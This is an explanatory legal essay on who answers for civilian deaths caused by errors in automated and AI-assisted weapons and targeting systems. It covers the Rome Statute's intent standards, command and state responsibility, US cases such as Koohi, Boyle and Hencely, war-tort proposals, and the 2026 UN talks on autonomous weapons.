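With or without a review, people who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. They must call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian. If they are in doubt, the protocol also requires them to treat a person as a civilian and to presume that a building normally used by civilians, such as a school, has no military use.

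A machine's identification can form part of this check, but how much more officers have to do depends partly on what they know about its errors. An officer who knows that half of a program's alarms are false still has good reason to doubt each one, and should make a radio call to resolve the doubt if there is time. When a missile is seconds away, the only feasible precautions may be those people took when they set the conditions for automatic fire.

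An officer who has never seen the system's error rate may have no doubt, and so no reason to apply the presumption. The officer's lack of doubt does not excuse the people who chose the system, who have their own duty to take feasible precautions in choosing how to attack. Asking for the test results is nearly always feasible.

### Intent, recklessness and honest mistake

Failing to verify a target is not automatically a crime. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, a person usually has to intend a result or know that it will follow in the ordinary course of events. An officer who honestly mistakes an airliner for a fighter therefore lacks the intent required for the crime of attacking civilians, even if a more careful officer would not have made the mistake.

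On 3 October 2015 an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The aircraft's targeting system had directed the crew to an open field, and they chose the hospital because it seemed to match the description of their intended target. The military disciplined 16 people but brought no criminal charges. US Central Command said in 2016 that the attack was not a war crime, because it resulted from human error and equipment failure and none of those involved had known the building was a hospital.

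Recklessness lies between intent and carelessness. A reckless person knows of a serious risk and takes it without good reason. In the 2003 case of General Stanislav Galić, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that recklessness was enough for the crime of attacking civilians. Judges at the International Criminal Court have generally required the accused to have been close to certain that harm would follow. Marta Bo, a scholar of international criminal law, has argued that this difference matters a great deal for autonomous weapons, because their users may accept a risk to civilians without wanting to harm them.

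Where recklessness is enough for criminal liability, a mistake can be a crime if the person who made it knew the system's error rate. Suppose a program mislabels one building in ten in a district where many buildings have changed use. An officer who has read the test report and has an hour to spare, but approves a strike without asking for a new satellite image, takes a grave risk for almost no benefit. An officer who relies on an equally inaccurate program to stop a missile seconds from a barracks may have a good reason to take the risk. The UN mission judged the outdated file on the Minab school to be worse than negligence, a finding close to recklessness.

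This standard also gives officers a perverse incentive not to read test reports, because they cannot consciously take a risk they don't know about. Some legal systems treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but prosecutors then have to prove that the ignorance was deliberate.

A different difficulty arises when a commander orders many strikes. If one strike in 1,000 hits the wrong building, a commander who orders 13,000 has a more than 99.999 per cent chance of hitting at least one. The legal scholar Kenneth Simons uses the term "statistical knowledge" for knowing that many acts together will almost certainly harm someone, though any one of them probably won't. He argues that it is usually less blameworthy than knowing that a particular act will harm someone. Otherwise, anyone who built enough motorways would be guilty of intentional killing, because some fatal crashes are almost certain.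 The near-certainty of a mistake is more useful as evidence that somebody should have tried to lower the error rate than as proof of intent.

National military law can also punish negligence. In April 1994, two American fighter pilots over northern Iraq mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing 26 people. The Air Force charged one pilot with negligent homicide and later dropped the case. An officer on the radar aircraft overhead faced a court-martial for dereliction of duty and was acquitted.

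### Why a machine is not a subordinate

Command responsibility makes commanders liable for crimes their subordinates commit. Under the Rome Statute, prosecutors must show that a military commander had effective control over the subordinates, knew or should have known about the crimes, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent them or have them punished. The "should have known" standard seems well suited to automated systems, because a commander could not avoid liability by ignoring a system's test reports.

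But command responsibility depends on a crime committed by a subordinate. A program that labels an ambulance hostile has no intent, so it commits no crime that a commander could have prevented or punished. A soldier can recognise an unlawful order and refuse it, which is part of why the law treats soldiers as responsible for their own acts. Hepworth and colleagues' comparison of a capable machine to a subordinate unit may help commanders write better orders, but it does not make the machine capable of committing a crime.

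The doctrine of command responsibility still covers crimes committed by the people who operate the machine. If a crew deliberately sets an automatic weapon to fire at civilian traffic, and the commander learns of it and does nothing, the crew and the commander may both be guilty. If nobody in the crew has committed a crime, prosecutors have to examine the commander's own decision to use the system and prove intent or recklessness in the ordinary way.

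### The state answers for every component

Under international law, the acts of a state's armed forces count as acts of the state, even when soldiers exceed their orders. If a battery shoots down a neutral airliner, the state cannot avoid responsibility by showing that a chip, a supplier's program or an operator was at fault. Without this rule, a government could avoid responsibility by contracting out more of its decisions.

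The injured state still has to show that the act broke an obligation. Where the obligation is to take feasible precautions, a known fault that nobody corrected is strong evidence of a breach. The involvement of many people makes it hard to convict any of them, but it may help the injured state. The Patriot crew at Dhahran did not know about data that the Army's project office had held for two weeks. If such a fault had killed foreign civilians, their government could have argued that the crew and the office belonged to the same state, and that the state therefore knew about the fault.

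After the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, Iran applied in May 1989 to the International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states. It set out its full case the following year (Islamic Republic of Iran, 1990). In a pleading published by the court, the United States stressed that it had immediately announced its intention to compensate the victims' families. The two governments settled in 1996, before the court ruled on who was responsible. The United States agreed to pay $61.8 million for the Iranian victims without admitting legal liability.

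### Iran Air 655 in an American court

Some of the families had meanwhile sued in California, accusing the United States of operating the ship negligently and several companies of designing the Aegis system badly. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected both claims in *Koohi v. United States* (1992).

The judges thought courts could review acts of war, and pointed out that the Supreme Court had reviewed the Navy's seizure of two fishing boats during the Spanish-American War. The claim against the government still failed because nobody can sue the United States without its consent. Congress has consented to many negligence suits, but not to those that arise from combatant activities in time of war. The judges applied that exception although Congress had never declared war on Iran.

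The court wrote that this exception depends on "the nature of the act and not the manner of its performance", so it applies no matter how careful the Navy was. The result would have been the same if the ship had shot down the airliner deliberately. Proof that commanders knew of weaknesses in Aegis would therefore not have helped the families.

The companies could not claim the government's immunity, but the Ninth Circuit held that in wartime neither the government nor its suppliers owe a duty of reasonable care to the people against whom the military directs authorised force. This applied to the passengers, whose aircraft had taken off from a joint civilian and military airport, flown near a combat zone and failed to tell the ship that it was civilian. Whether Aegis met its specification was therefore irrelevant, and the families never had a trial on whether its design was defective.

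One of the court's reasons for the wartime exception was that Congress did not want sailors to worry about lawsuits while making life-or-death decisions. That reason is persuasive for a captain with four minutes to decide, but much less so for an engineer who has years in peacetime to lay out a screen.

### When the specification protects the maker

The specification is decisive when a weapon harms the forces that use it. *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) concerned a Marine helicopter pilot who drowned after a crash. His father sued the manufacturer, arguing that the escape hatch should have opened inward, but the government's contract required it to open outward.

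The U.S. Supreme Court held that a supplier of military equipment has a defence against a design-defect claim if three conditions are met. The government must have approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment must have conformed to them, and the supplier must have warned the government of any dangers known to the supplier but not to the government. The court reasoned that the choice of design belonged to the government, and that suppliers would pass the cost of lawsuits on to the government.

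A supplier that builds a mistaken requirement exactly as written is therefore protected. American service members generally cannot sue their own government for injuries suffered in service either, so an injured sailor may have nobody to sue. The third condition gives a supplier with a bad test result a strong reason to report it, but no reason to run the test, because it covers only dangers the supplier knows about.

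In *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026), decided in April, the U.S. Supreme Court emphasised how narrow this defence is. In 2016 a Taliban operative employed at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan killed five people with a bomb he had built on the base. Winston Hencely, a soldier injured in the attack, sued the contractor Fluor for failing to supervise the bomber. The Army had found Fluor primarily responsible. The justices held, by six votes to three, that federal law did not block the suit, because Boyle protects a contractor only when the government directed the very conduct that the suit challenges.

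The court repeated an example from Boyle. If the government orders an air conditioner and specifies only its cooling capacity, the manufacturer can be liable for leaving out a safety feature. A requirement that a program flag 99 per cent of hostile tracks is similar because it specifies the result and leaves the method to the supplier. The supplier might meet that target and still face a claim over how it trained the program.

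The table applies these rules to an American ship that shoots down an American aircraft because its main screen omits altitude.

| What the government ordered | What the maker knew | Does the defence protect the maker? |
|---|---|---|
| A screen built to approved drawings that omit altitude | Nothing the government didn't know | Yes |
| The same screen | A danger that it kept from the government | No |
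| A screen on which officers can identify aircraft within ten seconds, with the layout left to the maker | Any | Generally not |
| A stock commercial screen | Any | Generally not |

Losing the defence does not make the maker liable, because the family would still have to prove that the design was defective. But the last row could matter a great deal for AI, because a commercial model that the Pentagon fields within 30 days of its public release looks much more like stock equipment than like the helicopter hatch. Suppliers may respond by asking the government for more detailed specifications or a promise to cover their losses.

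It is unclear what remains of Koohi, which the majority in Hencely does not mention. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor Operating in a Combat* (2026), the ruling overturned the broader protection that some other appeals courts had given contractors in combat. In Koohi, the Ninth Circuit relied on the absence of any duty of care, and that reasoning may survive. But the justices wrote that any wartime protection could extend only to what is fairly the military's own conduct or decision. That clearly includes firing a missile, but it might not include the layout of a screen if the maker chose it.

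Justice Samuel Alito, in dissent, feared that such trials would expose sensitive documents and put commanders on the witness stand. That seems likely with AI, since a supplier's natural defence would be to blame the officers who deployed its model. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress could restore wider protection, limit it further or leave the question to the courts.

### War torts, strict liability and logs

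Under all these rules, an error can kill civilians without anyone having to pay compensation. In 2016 Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, argued that autonomous weapons could seriously violate the law of war without any person acting intentionally or recklessly. She proposed making states liable for such violations as "war torts". A tort is a civil wrong for which a victim can claim compensation. In 2022 she extended the proposal to civilian harm from lawful attacks.

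A 1972 treaty sets a precedent for making states pay without proof of fault. Under it, a state that launches a space object is liable for any damage the object does on the ground. In 1978 a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor broke up over Canada, and the Soviet Union later paid three million Canadian dollars.

Under this kind of strict liability, victims would not have to prove what anyone knew about a system, which would avoid many disputes over secret documents. Instead, knowledge of a fault would matter because the state could save money by fixing it. If a faulty program killed 20 civilians a year and the state paid $500,000 for each death, compensation would total $10 million a year. A repair that cost $8 million and halved the deaths would pay for itself in less than two years.

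Charles Dunlap, a former senior US Air Force lawyer, argued in 2016 that existing law already offers enough ways to hold people to account. Others object that a rich state might treat compensation as a fee for killing civilians. A compensation rule limited to autonomous weapons could also give states a financial reason to choose deadlier methods. If a machine would kill one civilian where human crews would kill two, but the state pays only for the machine's victim, using human crews is cheaper. Crootof's later version avoids this by covering all weapons, but it would cost states far more and require their agreement.

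Making manufacturers strictly liable would pressure the people who can change the design. Manufacturers would also have to pay for harm caused by a commander's decision to use a system outside its operating domain, unless they could recover the money from the government.

A more modest proposal is to require logs and incident reports. A useful log would record the software's version, inputs, output and confidence, and what each person saw and did. Without one, a court can hardly establish whether an officer ignored a warning or never received it. The European Union's AI Act requires logs and reports of serious incidents for high-risk civilian systems, but exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes.

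Armed forces object that logs reveal tactics, and people may report less if their reports can be used to convict them. To encourage reporting, civil aviation separates safety investigations, whose only purpose is to prevent accidents, from proceedings about blame. An armed force could do the same, as long as victims' lawyers could still obtain the machine's logs.

### The Red Cross and the UN talks

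The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, accepts that decision aids may help commanders gather information and spare civilians, but holds that these aids should support human judgment and not replace it. Two of its advisers, Ruben Stewart and Georgia Hinds, argued in 2023 that slowing decisions down can prevent civilian deaths. Their argument is hard to reconcile with buying an aid mainly for its speed.

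The ICRC has sought binding rules on autonomous weapons since 2021. It would ban those whose effects their users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, ban those that target people, and restrict the rest. Under the first ban, users would have to know how reliable a weapon is before using it. In August the ICRC (2026) published a working paper on what a binding agreement should contain.

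Governments discussed such an agreement in Geneva in November, at a conference on the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating binding rules, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). But the conference decides by consensus, and the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia maintained that existing law was sufficient.

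Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that on the last night, at about two in the morning on 21 November, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed. Løvold, who wants a treaty, concludes that states serious about one will have to pursue it elsewhere.

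The Swiss president of the conference called the compromise a significant step forward. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. In a statement to the UN Security Council on 24 November, ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric urged that no weapon, technology or method of war put the fighting beyond human control (Spoljaric, 2026, *ICRC president*).

A group of government experts will draft the instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide afterwards whether to make it binding. Under the UN guidance that JURIST cites, a weapon is autonomous only if it works without human intervention, so the new rules would not cover a program that recommends a thousand targets for officers to approve.
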